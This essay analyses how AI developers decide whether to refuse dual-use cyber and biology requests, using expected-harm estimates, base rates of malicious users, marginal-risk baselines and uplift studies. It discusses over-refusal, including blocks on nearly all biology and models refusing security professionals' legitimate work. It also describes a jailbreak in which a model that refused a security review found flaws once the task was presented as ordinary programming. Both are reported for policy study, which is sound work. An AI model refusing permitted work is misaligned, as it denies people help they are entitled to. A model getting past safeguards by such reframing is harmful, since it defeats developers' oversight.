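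Uncertainty also favours blocking when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that laboratory obstacles reduce u to one in a million, but sees a 1% chance that the original figure of 0.1% is right. The expected harm is still about $110 a request, and nearly all of it comes from that 1% chance. The developer would have to be about 99.6% sure before the calculation favoured answering. Critics of biology safeguards can fairly object that hardly anyone can be that sure of anything in this field, so in practice the calculation puts the whole burden of proof on them.

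Tail risk can dominate the calculation in cyber as well. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the total harm. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 cost $100 billion. The average cost would rise from $1 million to about $11 million, and the expected harm from $10 to $110 a request, so the developer should block these requests. A developer that counts the worst case in biology but only the typical case in cyber has assumed a difference between the fields before calculating it.

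Some people would reject the rule because it adds up losses as if they were all alike. Under the rule, a $10 trillion pandemic is as bad as ten million cyberattacks costing $1 million each. But most companies recover from an attack, and developers can tighten their safeguards after the first hundred, whereas nobody can bring back the people who die in a pandemic. A developer that cares about this difference can give irreversible losses extra weight. If it counts them ten times, the harm in the case with severe laboratory obstacles rises from $10 to $100 a request, and the decision changes from answering to blocking.

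A related argument for blocking first is that a developer can lift a block later but can't take back an answer. This is a good reason to start cautiously with a new model. The argument gets weaker with time because delay can also do irreversible harm. If a block slows drug research, some patients may die before a treatment arrives.

The most troubling objection is that tiny probabilities of huge harm can justify blocking anything. With b at $50 and H at $10 trillion, the developer should block whenever q·u is above about one in 200 billion. Nobody can show that q·u is lower than that for a question about how cells divide. Philosophers discuss an extreme version called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance of honesty seems to make handing it over worthwhile. A rule that implies you should hand over the wallet is flawed.

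One reply is that a probability can look tiny only because it is measured per request. In the biology example, each answer adds a one in a billion chance of a pandemic. If a model received 100 million such requests a year, the chance would be about one in ten each year, which is too high to ignore. The developer should consider the total risk because it is choosing a policy for all of those requests. For the same reason, the popular solution of disregarding probabilities below some floor works only if the floor applies to the whole policy. Otherwise, a developer could accept any risk by dividing it into small enough pieces.

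Huge benefits can also have tiny probabilities. Suppose that one in a billion answers to honest biologists prevented a $10 trillion pandemic. That would add $10,000 to the value of each answer, enough to favor answering in the original biology example. Anyone who counts unlikely disasters also has to count unlikely benefits, and the two may roughly cancel when there is no particular reason to expect either.

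Evidence of a specific route to harm breaks the tie. Such a route requires a plausible attacker, a step the attacker can't manage alone, and an answer that would get them past it. A request for help making a virus more transmissible has such a route, but a question about cell division doesn't, because any textbook answers it and u is practically zero. The objection is therefore strong against a block on nearly all biology, like the one at Fable 5's launch, but much weaker against a block on selected virology work.

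### The guidance from NIST and Irregular

NIST's draft has separate appendices for the two fields. For chemical and biological misuse, it suggests working through individual scenarios, such as the release of a transmissible virus. Developers would judge each scenario by the severity of the harm, how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do, and how likely the model is to get the attacker past particular barriers. These criteria correspond roughly to H and u.

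NIST then sorts chemical and biological tasks into three profiles and suggests access rules for each. Reviewing literature or planning experiments is "mixed dual-use", which may call for a basic identity check and monitoring. Laboratory troubleshooting and making an agent are "high-impact dual-use", for which a developer may also confirm that the user belongs to an institution. Spreading an agent, or evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders, is "predominantly harmful" and may call for highly restricted access. In the rule's terms, the scheme requires a lower q where u·H is higher.

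NIST doubts that multiplying likelihood by impact will work in most cases of cyber misuse. A model may make thousands of ordinary attacks slightly easier, and nobody can estimate the likelihood of each one. NIST keeps that method for rare, severe events. For the rest, it suggests starting with what a type of attack costs today and estimating how much the model would add. If a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time, each attack takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 25% more of them. If such attacks now cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), the model would add $250 million. NIST warns that the real effect could be smaller, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because easier attacks may attract more attackers.

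NIST's two appendices also differ on blocking. For biology, NIST notes that the harm can be severe enough to require highly effective safeguards from the first day. For cyber, it accepts that developers may be unable to stop all misuse without also blocking some harmless work, and suggests adding account monitoring and early access for verified defenders. Much of this difference reflects a judgement about how badly filters separate malicious cyber users from legitimate ones, rather than leniency towards cyber. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

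Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose a more detailed scheme that covers only cyber. They argue that developers should judge a request by its technical content and ignore its stated purpose, because attackers can lie about it. In one test, they gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different introductions, and all three models refused one and carried out the other.

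The framework rates each request on five scales. Offensive action contribution is the portion of an attack that the model would carry out, and technical complexity is the level of expertise in the answer. Together, these two scales stand in for u. Offensive risk covers the severity of the harm, its potential spread and whether it is reversible, so it is close to H. Defensive benefit is part of b. The fifth scale is how often legitimate users make such a request.

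Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them can deserve different rules because the model contributes different amounts to an attack. On the contribution scale, a model asked to scan private code for common vulnerabilities makes a minimal contribution. The contribution is meaningful if the user also asks for an exploit, and it approaches full automation if the user asks the model to find targets on the internet and attack them.

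A developer can combine the ratings into different policies. The strictest of Linder and colleagues' three examples allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. That policy would block a request to review the security settings of an organisation's internet address records, because experts rated the request medium risk. But they also thought the review would contribute almost nothing to an attack and would significantly help defenders. A policy that is based on H but not u will often make this kind of mistake, in biology as much as in cyber.

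The framework has weaknesses that the rule shares. It rates requests one at a time, so it can miss an attack split into small steps. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as an example. Linder and colleagues also leave developers to choose between averaging over the attacks an answer could support and assuming the worst one. As the $100 billion example shows, this choice can decide the outcome.

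The largest gap concerns q, because the framework's fifth scale counts legitimate requests but no scale counts malicious ones. A rare request may come from an attacker or from an administrator doing a yearly task. Linder and colleagues suggest that the ratio of malicious to legitimate use may matter more than either number alone, but they leave that question to future work.

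## How many legitimate and malicious users each field has

Estimating the base rate for a kind of request requires knowing how many people make it for legitimate reasons and how many make it to cause harm. The available figures come from workforce surveys, registers and police reports, not from AI companies' records of requests, so they show who might ask a model for help but give only a rough idea of who does.

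### Legitimate users

The usual estimate of the cybersecurity workforce comes from a yearly survey by ISC2, an association of certified security professionals. ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) puts the global workforce at 5.5 million people, including 1.3 million in the United States. The true total is probably higher, because the regional figures cover only 18 countries and exclude China and India. ISC2 thinks those two countries need another 3.1 million security workers combined, so they presumably already employ many.

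The definition of a security worker may be too generous. ISC2's 2021 study surveyed people who spent as little as a quarter of their time on security, according to Security Magazine. The US workforce may also have shrunk since 2024, although the evidence is a fall in job postings, which doesn't necessarily mean fewer people are employed. CyberSN, a recruitment company, counted 235,786 US postings in the first nine months of 2026, 26.4% fewer than a year earlier, in its *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026).

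Security workers are only a small part of the legitimate users in cybersecurity. A software developer may ask a model whether a login page is safe, an administrator may want help reading the logs after a suspected break-in, and a student may be practising on a machine built to be hacked. Common estimates put the number of software developers alone in the tens of millions.

Far fewer people write exploits, but writing them is still routine paid work. Penetration testers do it to show a client that a flaw matters, and employers want more penetration testers. In ISC2's 2024 survey, 24% of respondents said their teams were short of penetration testing skills.

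Life scientists are harder to count because the term can cover university researchers, laboratory technicians, drug developers and graduate students, but there are probably millions worldwide. Far more people have questions about biology, including patients trying to understand a test result and teenagers revising for an exam.

Very few people work with the most dangerous pathogens. The United States keeps a list of "select agents", organisms and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops, and regulates who may possess, use or transfer them. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's 2024 annual report, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had an active security risk assessment, the personal check required for access. The country had about 146 cybersecurity workers for every person with an active assessment.

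The register only roughly matches the group of people who have a legitimate reason to ask about dangerous pathogens. It includes specialists in crop and poultry diseases, whose work has little to do with pandemics. It leaves out everyone outside the United States, and researchers who study unlisted viruses or do only computational work.

### Malicious users

Police figures on cybercriminals are old and often cover more than hacking. TechRadar's *The UK is losing the war against cybercriminals* reported that in 2016 the UK's National Crime Agency blamed much of the most serious threat on a "few hundred" international cybercriminals. The agency's assessment also cited 2.46 million cyber incidents in the UK during 2015. Newsweek conflated the two figures, attributing all 2.46 million incidents to the few hundred criminals, which would be more than 8,000 incidents each if there were 300 of them.

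Wider counts depend heavily on the definition. The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment of Serious and Organised Crime 2020* estimated that at least 350,000 people in the UK were involved in such crime. A year later, the agency's *Protecting the public from serious and organised crime* gave a minimum of 69,281. The later figure left out child sexual abuse, so the drop doesn't show that crime fell. Both figures include drug dealers and traffickers, and neither shows how many were hackers.

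It is also unclear how serious an offence must be for the offender to count as a malicious user. The National Crime Agency studied people aged 10 to 21 and found that young offenders often want recognition from their peers and wrongly believe that low-level offences will not attract attention. A teenager who knocks a rival's game server offline intends harm in some sense, but counting every such teenager would make the base rate a poor guide to serious attacks.

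AI companies' figures are closer to what a developer needs, but they cover only the misuse that the companies detected. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in a year may also include several accounts per person.

These figures allow estimates of the malicious share that differ by a factor of about 3,000. Comparing 300 serious criminals with ISC2's 5.5 million workers gives about one malicious person in 18,000. If all 69,281 people in UK organised crime were hackers, and only the UK's 349,360 security workers had honest reasons to ask, the share would be about one in six. Neither is a serious estimate.

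Records are better for biology because non-state attacks are rare enough to list individually. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) describes one of the largest in US history, in which a cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella. Its other examples include a 1972 plot to contaminate Chicago's water supply and the 2001 anthrax letters.

The most useful dataset comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which non-state actors pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mostly for ideological reasons. About 130 of these events, or roughly four a year, involved a biological agent. Only 28 got as far as an attack or attempted attack.

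Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in that database has involved a toxin, a poison made by a living thing, such as ricin from castor beans. Toxins can kill, but they do not spread between people. START keeps a smaller database of purely criminal cases, mainly from 2014 to 2023, and all 29 of its biological cases also involved toxins. A third database covers 541 identified criminals and ideological attackers, going back to 1932, of whom 245 pursued or used biological agents.

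Earlier counts were similarly low. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 review that found 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Other estimates ranged from about one incident every three years to three or four a year. Many of the incidents were hoaxes or threats, or caused no casualties.

More people may ask a model about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than ever try to use them. Binder knows of 32 abandoned plots involving these weapons, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. He also thinks many people who carried out conventional attacks may have looked into unconventional weapons first. Those people might have asked a chatbot about such weapons even though the database has no record of their interest.

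### How the denominator changes the result

The table gives illustrative base rates for groups of different sizes. Its only published figure is the 8,902 people on the US register. The ten malicious people in biology are a loose guess based on START's four events a year, at two or three people per event. The other counts are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

| People who ask about | Legitimate | Malicious | Base rate |
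|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security of any kind | 30 million | 30,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Writing exploits | 300,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 31 |
| Biology or health of any kind | 100 million | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| Professional life science | 1 million | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Work with US select agents | 8,902 | 10 | 1 in 890 |
| Making one particular virus spread more easily | 100 | 1 | 1 in 101 |

In cyber, moving from the broadest category to the narrow one raises the base rate of malicious users only about thirtyfold, because so many honest people write exploits for a living. In biology, the same move raises it about 100,000-fold. People who agree on the number of attackers in biology can therefore cite one in 101 to argue for strict rules or one in 10 million to argue for lenient ones.

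A classifier should use the base rate of malicious users for each kind of request. People from across the general public ask how vaccines work, so suspicion of them would almost always be misplaced. But so few people ask how to make a particular virus more transmissible that even one malicious person among them noticeably raises the rate.

Narrowing the denominator of a base rate requires narrowing the numerator too, which is easy to forget. Most of the recorded offenders in biology wanted toxins such as ricin, and few would have had any use for advice on viral transmission. Keeping all ten in the bottom row would give a base rate of one in 11, which would greatly overstate how likely the average virologist is to be malicious. The select agent row has a similar problem because it compares a guess at the number of attackers worldwide with a register of people in the United States.

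The US register allows a rough check on that row. In 2024 the programme denied access to 18 people and passed 14 security-related matters to the FBI for possible investigation. Even if each of the 14 had concerned a different registered person who was planning an attack, which is very unlikely, the share would have been about one in 640. (It would still miss anyone who had aroused no suspicion.)

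The share of malicious requests in cyber may be higher than the share of malicious users. One criminal who automates an attack can send a model thousands of requests a day, far more than a student who asks a few questions before an exam.

Biology as a whole probably has a much lower base rate of malice than cybersecurity, but the difference could disappear for narrow tasks. Nobody can count attackers precisely enough to distinguish one malicious person in the bottom row from four, and with four the base rate would be one in 26, higher than for exploit writing.

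Across most of biology, the people asking are less likely to mean harm than the people asking about security, and in the weighing formula a lower base rate of malicious users favours answering. The argument that honest people rarely need dangerous biological knowledge, while security professionals need to hack every day, supports strict biology rules only for narrow pathogen tasks. If stricter rules for biology are justified, the reason has to be how much an answer helps an attacker or how much harm an attack could do.

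### How many people a block affects

The ratio of malicious to honest users helps determine whether a developer should block a task, but the number of honest users determines how many people complain about a block. Suppose two tasks have the same base rate, benefit and expected harm, but one has 300,000 honest users and the other has 100. The formula gives the same answer for both, but blocking the first affects 3,000 times as many people, some of whom will be important customers.

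If a classifier wrongly interrupted one in ten of the security workers ISC2 counts, it would affect 550,000 people. The same error rate among people registered to work with select agents would affect about 890. Including developers and administrators would add many more people to the cyber total.

Security teams also have practical reasons to object to refusals. In ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), 36% of respondents reported cuts to security budgets, and a quarter said their organisations were turning to AI and automation to fill skills gaps. A team that uses a model in place of a specialist it cannot afford may have nobody else to ask when the model refuses.

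OpenAI responded to customer pressure when it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions for vetted users. Some of its partners had complained that earlier models refused dual-use security questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its trusted access programme. Anthropic faced similar demand at the time but gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, so customer pressure does not by itself determine a developer's policy.

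Anthropic's August 2026 cut in biology fallbacks mainly helped students and patients, who far outnumber professional researchers. Pressure from so many people may have contributed to the change, but their questions were also the safest to answer, so the cut is weak evidence that Anthropic acted only because of the number of people affected.

Biologists also have some power as customers. Alongside its restrictions, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions that month, and a drug company may have few researchers but a lot of money. Complaints are still a poor measure of the harm a block does, because the people who will eventually need the drug aren't the users being blocked.

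A small profession may still have more trouble getting a bad rule changed. If a classifier mistakenly blocks a common programming task, thousands of people will report it within days. If it blocks a rare virology technique, the few laboratories affected may switch to another model or give up, and the developer may never learn that their requests were harmless.

### State programmes and hidden intent

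Biology's low count of malicious users includes only publicly known people. START compiles its databases from open sources, and its list of individuals excludes unidentified attackers. More than a third of the people on that list operated in the United States, which Binder thinks probably reflects the openness of the US courts more than the number of attackers there. China reported 24 events over the whole period, 22 of them in 1998 and all by a single group. A change in what one government chose to publish could therefore look like an increase in terrorism.

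The databases deliberately exclude state weapons programmes. By most accounts, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. A single state programme could add about 1,000 malicious people to a population of a million life scientists. That would be a hundred times the figure in the table, and would raise the base rate for professional life science to the one in 1,000 assumed for cyber.

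Scientists in secret state biology programmes would change the base rate only if they put their questions to a commercial model. Their governments have good reason not to share their plans with an American company that keeps records. Yet the people in Anthropic's five published biology cases had evaded regional controls to reach Claude, so some users with unclear aims will take that risk. Police counts of cybercriminals also miss many state hackers, so adjusting the biology figure for hidden state activity would mean adjusting the cyber figure too.

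Hidden intent is a more serious problem among trained people. Binder finds that sophisticated biological work by non-state actors is extremely rare and limited to crimes involving insiders, who have legitimate access to materials or laboratories. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Such an insider might well pass an identity check, and a person can also turn malicious years after being approved.

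The historical count may also be a poor guide to the future, because it covers a period when anyone who wanted a biological weapon had to work without a capable AI model. If models make the work easier, people who would once have given up or built a bomb may try to make a biological weapon instead.

These are good reasons to treat ten malicious people a year as a guess that could be much too low, but they do not show that the base rate is higher in biology than in cyber. For the rate in professional life science to be higher than in cyber, the field would need about 1,000 malicious users of AI models, or more if the cyber count is also too low.

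## What an attacker can already get without the model

Biology probably has a smaller share of malicious users than computer security, so stricter rules for biology need some other justification. One possible justification is that a model adds less to what a hacker can do than to what a biological attacker can do, because hackers already have many other tools.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra risk a model creates compared with a stated baseline. If an attacker would succeed 20% of the time with existing tools and 21% of the time with the model, the model adds one percentage point, which is the u in the weighing formula. Attributing the whole 21% to the model would overstate its effect by a factor of 21.

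*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gave an early statement of the idea, applied to open models, which anyone can download and run. In its method, the analyst first identifies the threat, then assesses the risk that existed before the model and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions. Existing defences matter because a model that writes fraudulent emails, for example, adds little risk if spam filters catch those emails regardless of who wrote them.

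Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, including one on cyberattacks and one on biology, and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six may still be right about the danger, but they didn't show that open models increased it.

### The public stock in each field

Hackers can get many tools and exploits for free. Kapoor and colleagues mention Metasploit, a free framework for penetration testing, and fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Public databases collect exploits for known vulnerabilities. Criminals who can't make their own ransomware or break into a network themselves can rent ransomware from some groups and buy access to compromised networks from others.

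Much of the publicly available attack code is ready to run. Someone who downloads a working exploit doesn't need to understand the vulnerability behind it, so a model that writes the same exploit helps that person very little. But public exploits mostly work against systems without the latest patches, so a model that finds unknown flaws in well-defended software helps an attacker much more.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, and they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with one. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions now look less safe. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks the UK's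 AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. No free hacking tool can do anything close to that, so the availability of existing tools supports leniency towards ordinary hacking requests but not towards the most advanced ones.

Public sources in biology mostly provide descriptions, and an attacker cannot download a finished biological weapon the way they can download an exploit. Textbooks, research papers and genetic databases contain a lot of accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but it is scattered and written for trained readers, who are expected to fill in the gaps. A model may therefore help by gathering the relevant information, explaining it and correcting a reader's mistakes, even if every fact it uses is already public.

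Attackers can already get less help with biological attacks than with cyberattacks. This leaves more room for a model to help, but it doesn't prove that the help is dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues suggested that information might not be the main barrier to a biological attack. If the main barrier is laboratory work, better information may add little to an attacker's chance of success. Researchers have to run laboratory trials to test whether that is the case.

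### The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5

Within days of the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, the US government and Anthropic clashed over what cyber attackers could already do without the models. Amazon researchers had asked Fable 5 to review code with known vulnerabilities for security problems. The model refused, but it repaired the flaws when the researchers presented the task as ordinary programming. It had to find the flaws to repair them, so an attacker could have used the same method to look for weaknesses.

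Accounts differ on how far the model went beyond that. Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Katie Moussouris, a security expert Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, wrote that the researchers turned the model's output into test scripts by hand.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026). By Friday evening the Commerce Department had barred Anthropic from providing either model to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial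 AI model already in wide public use.

The two sides also disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

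Anthropic defended itself by citing its finding that weaker models, including its own, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. It concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result. About 100 security professionals supported its position in an open letter, saying that other companies' models could review code in much the same way. The letter and Moussouris's review make Anthropic's claim more credible, but neither was a repeat of the comparison by a neutral party.

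The government made a different comparison. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market posed less risk because they had not exceeded the capability level of Mythos. This claim concerns what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, whereas Anthropic tested what this particular failure had let through. A bypass that releases only harmless answers can still be worrying if a variation on it might release dangerous ones. However, Anthropic said that officials had not given it specific concerns, and Moussouris's description of the technique gave no sign that it unlocked the model's strongest abilities.

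Moussouris argued that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the problem because any attempt would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique almost every time, so she was wrong that no fix was possible. But the classifier also interrupted more harmless coding work, so she was at least partly right about the drawbacks.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. The settlement did not establish which baseline the government should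 use the next time someone finds a jailbreak.

### Scoring what a jailbreak adds

Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, such as scanners, fuzzers and other public models. Breadth is how many different attack tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. Assessors may raise the resulting level if they think it is too low for the danger, but they cannot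 lower it.

If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the assessors rate it CJS-0 without considering the other three axes, even if the technique is public and works every time.

In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that made a model reveal the Log4Shell vulnerability would have scored high on capability gain in December 2021 but would score zero today. Attackers can still use Log4Shell to damage unpatched machines, but they no longer need the model to find it.

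If Anthropic's tests in June were right, Amazon's technique would also score at or near zero. Anthropic had therefore proposed a scale that favoured its own side of the dispute, although it was developing the scale with partners including Amazon. But outsiders can check a score by giving the same task to other models and comparing the answers.

The axis is less reliable when attackers differ in skill, because the same answer can help a beginner a lot and an expert not at all. Anthropic gives its highest capability score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or significantly speed up experts, while OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about help to novices. A developer that applied the novice test to hacking would find more uplift from answering ordinary requests, because many beginners can't use the free tools without help.

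### Written tests of biological uplift

Researchers can estimate uplift in biology by giving people a written task, with or without a model, and comparing the results. Early studies found little uplift. The research institute RAND published a study in January 2024 in which small teams planned a large biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. Experts rated the plans on a nine-point scale and found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

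OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, with 50 people who had biology doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies as evidence that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack.

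That was a reasonable conclusion in early 2024, but small trials can easily miss a modest effect, and OpenAI compared only about 25 experts who had the model with 25 who didn't. Both studies also used models far weaker than those on sale in 2026.

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in April 2025, made it harder to argue that models only repeat textbooks. Virologists wrote its 322 questions about problems that arise in virology experiments, aiming for questions that a web search wouldn't easily answer. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. However, the test compares a model with experts, so it doesn't measure how much better an attacker would do with the model than without it.

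Anthropic ran a trial closer to that question before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about two and a half times as high. Each group had only about ten people, and a higher score for a plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. But Anthropic had measured a large effect on written plans, where RAND and OpenAI had found no significant one.

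In August 2026, Anthropic made the stronger claim that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give a malicious user significant uplift, which it defined as capabilities the user "could not find anywhere else". The announcement included no study design or numbers to support the claim.

When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 in a November exercise, graders thought the participants' reports would take weeks to reproduce without the model. They also gave every report low marks for feasibility, so the model may save a lot of work on plans that would still fail. The exercise measured days of work, while the 2025 trial scored plans, so comparing the two results can't show how quickly uplift has grown.

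These written tests suggest that u in biology is no longer close to zero for planning and troubleshooting. They don't show that it is higher than in cyber, because no study has measured both fields on the same scale. A better test could follow the design of the June comparison. A developer could give weaker models the biology requests it now blocks and have experts mark the answers. If the weaker models did as well as Fable 5, those blocks would no longer be justified. Anthropic evidently expects weaker models to do worse, since it diverts the requests to Opus 5 on the grounds that Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much.

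### Fixed and moving baselines

A model's uplift can look large or small depending on the baseline. In the invented example below, an attacker who uses a new model succeeds 10% of the time.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 2% | 8 points |
| The developer's previous model | 6% | 4 points |
| The best rival model | 9% | 1 point |

OpenAI uses the first kind of baseline for its High threshold in biology. Its High threshold in cyber, as quoted in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, refers to "existing bottlenecks" without specifying a year.

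OpenAI may change these definitions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, but it was still applying the April 2025 version in late October (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026).

Anthropic's July rule on vulnerability finding is the clearest example in cyber of a baseline that changes. The rule depended on what other widely available models could find, so a blocked request could become acceptable as soon as a competitor released a model that could find the same vulnerabilities.

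The contrast between a moving baseline in cyber and a fixed one in biology partly reflects a difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. When Anthropic claims that Fable 5 offers biological help unavailable "anywhere else," it is also comparing the model with whatever exists today. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cyber has no baseline, because it depends on what a model can do to well-defended systems.

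A moving baseline keeps developers from blocking answers that attackers can easily get elsewhere, but it also lets many small increases in risk add up. Suppose every developer accepts one percentage point more risk than the best rival model poses. After ten such releases, the attacker in the table would succeed 19% of the time instead of 9%, even though every release met the standard. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem and recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

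Developers have written this kind of comparison into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks referred to competitors' models when judging risk. One careless release could therefore lead several of them to relax their safeguards at once. They might also relax them by mistake, because a company can't easily tell how capable a rival's model is or what safeguards protect it. A powerful model behind strong classifiers gives attackers much less help than its test scores suggest. Open-weight models are a more reliable baseline because users can remove their safeguards, although they usually lag behind the best closed models in ability.

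Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements, for biology as well as cyber, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer. The safeguards for a High model can therefore depend on what other developers do, even though OpenAI uses the fixed 2021 baseline to decide whether a model counts as High.

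Critics reject the whole approach as an excuse. *Marginal risk is BS*, another forum post, compares an AI developer to a badly run laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, or about 11% over a year. If ten such laboratories already exist, the chance that at least one causes a pandemic that year is about 70%, and an eleventh adds only about three percentage points. The eleventh's marginal risk looks smaller because a pandemic is already likely, but it is as dangerous as the first, and a regulator would want to close all eleven.

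Other industries use marginal risk, though not usually in this way. European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. But as Williams and colleagues point out, an aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

A fixed baseline avoids this gradual loosening, but it becomes less useful every year as more models count as High for help that is available everywhere. Once nearly every capable model is above the threshold, developers can no longer use it to identify which models need special care. If a developer then blocks help that people can get from any other chatbot, the block wastes honest users' time while barely hindering attackers.

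The 2021 baseline is also hard to test because participants in the comparison group would have to avoid modern search engines, which include AI-written answers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes another difficulty: the threshold doesn't specify how many novices the model has to help. A model that enables one novice in 10,000 presents a very different risk from one that enables all of them.

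A third option is to define thresholds without either baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common thresholds for cyber and biological misuse that start from expected harm. A developer would estimate the likely harm under given release conditions, regardless of what its rivals had done. This would make the two fields easier to compare, but it requires estimates of probability and damage that nobody has for biology.

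Until those estimates exist, developers need both baselines, for different decisions. A fixed baseline shows how much danger AI as a whole has added, which a government needs to know when it decides whether the industry has added too much. A moving baseline is better for deciding whether to block a particular request, because a block prevents harm only if the attacker can't easily get the answer elsewhere.

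The moving baseline is also easier to justify in cyber than in biology. By the time every scanner could find Log4Shell, defenders had the scanners too, and a patch was available to anyone who ran the software. But the fact that several models can help someone work with a dangerous virus doesn't make anyone immune to it. So a developer that relaxes its biological safeguards because its rivals have relaxed theirs can't assume that defences have improved in the meantime.

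## The steps between knowledge and harm

Someone with a good plan for a biological attack still has to carry it out in a laboratory, where a chatbot can only give advice. Hacking is done entirely on a computer, and a model that can write and run code may do much of that work itself. Developers restricted help with biology first and still restrict it more, although this difference seems like a reason to restrict help with hacking more.

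### The two chains

A biological attacker has to plan the attack, acquire an agent or the materials for one, produce it, test that it works and release it. A cyber attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), gets into its network, moves on to the machines that matter and does something harmful there, such as locking files. An attacker who wants money, rather than to spy or sabotage, then collects a payment.

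If every step has to succeed, the attacker's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The example below uses invented figures. In it, a model can help with planning and acquisition, which depend on knowledge, but not with the other three steps, which are physical work.

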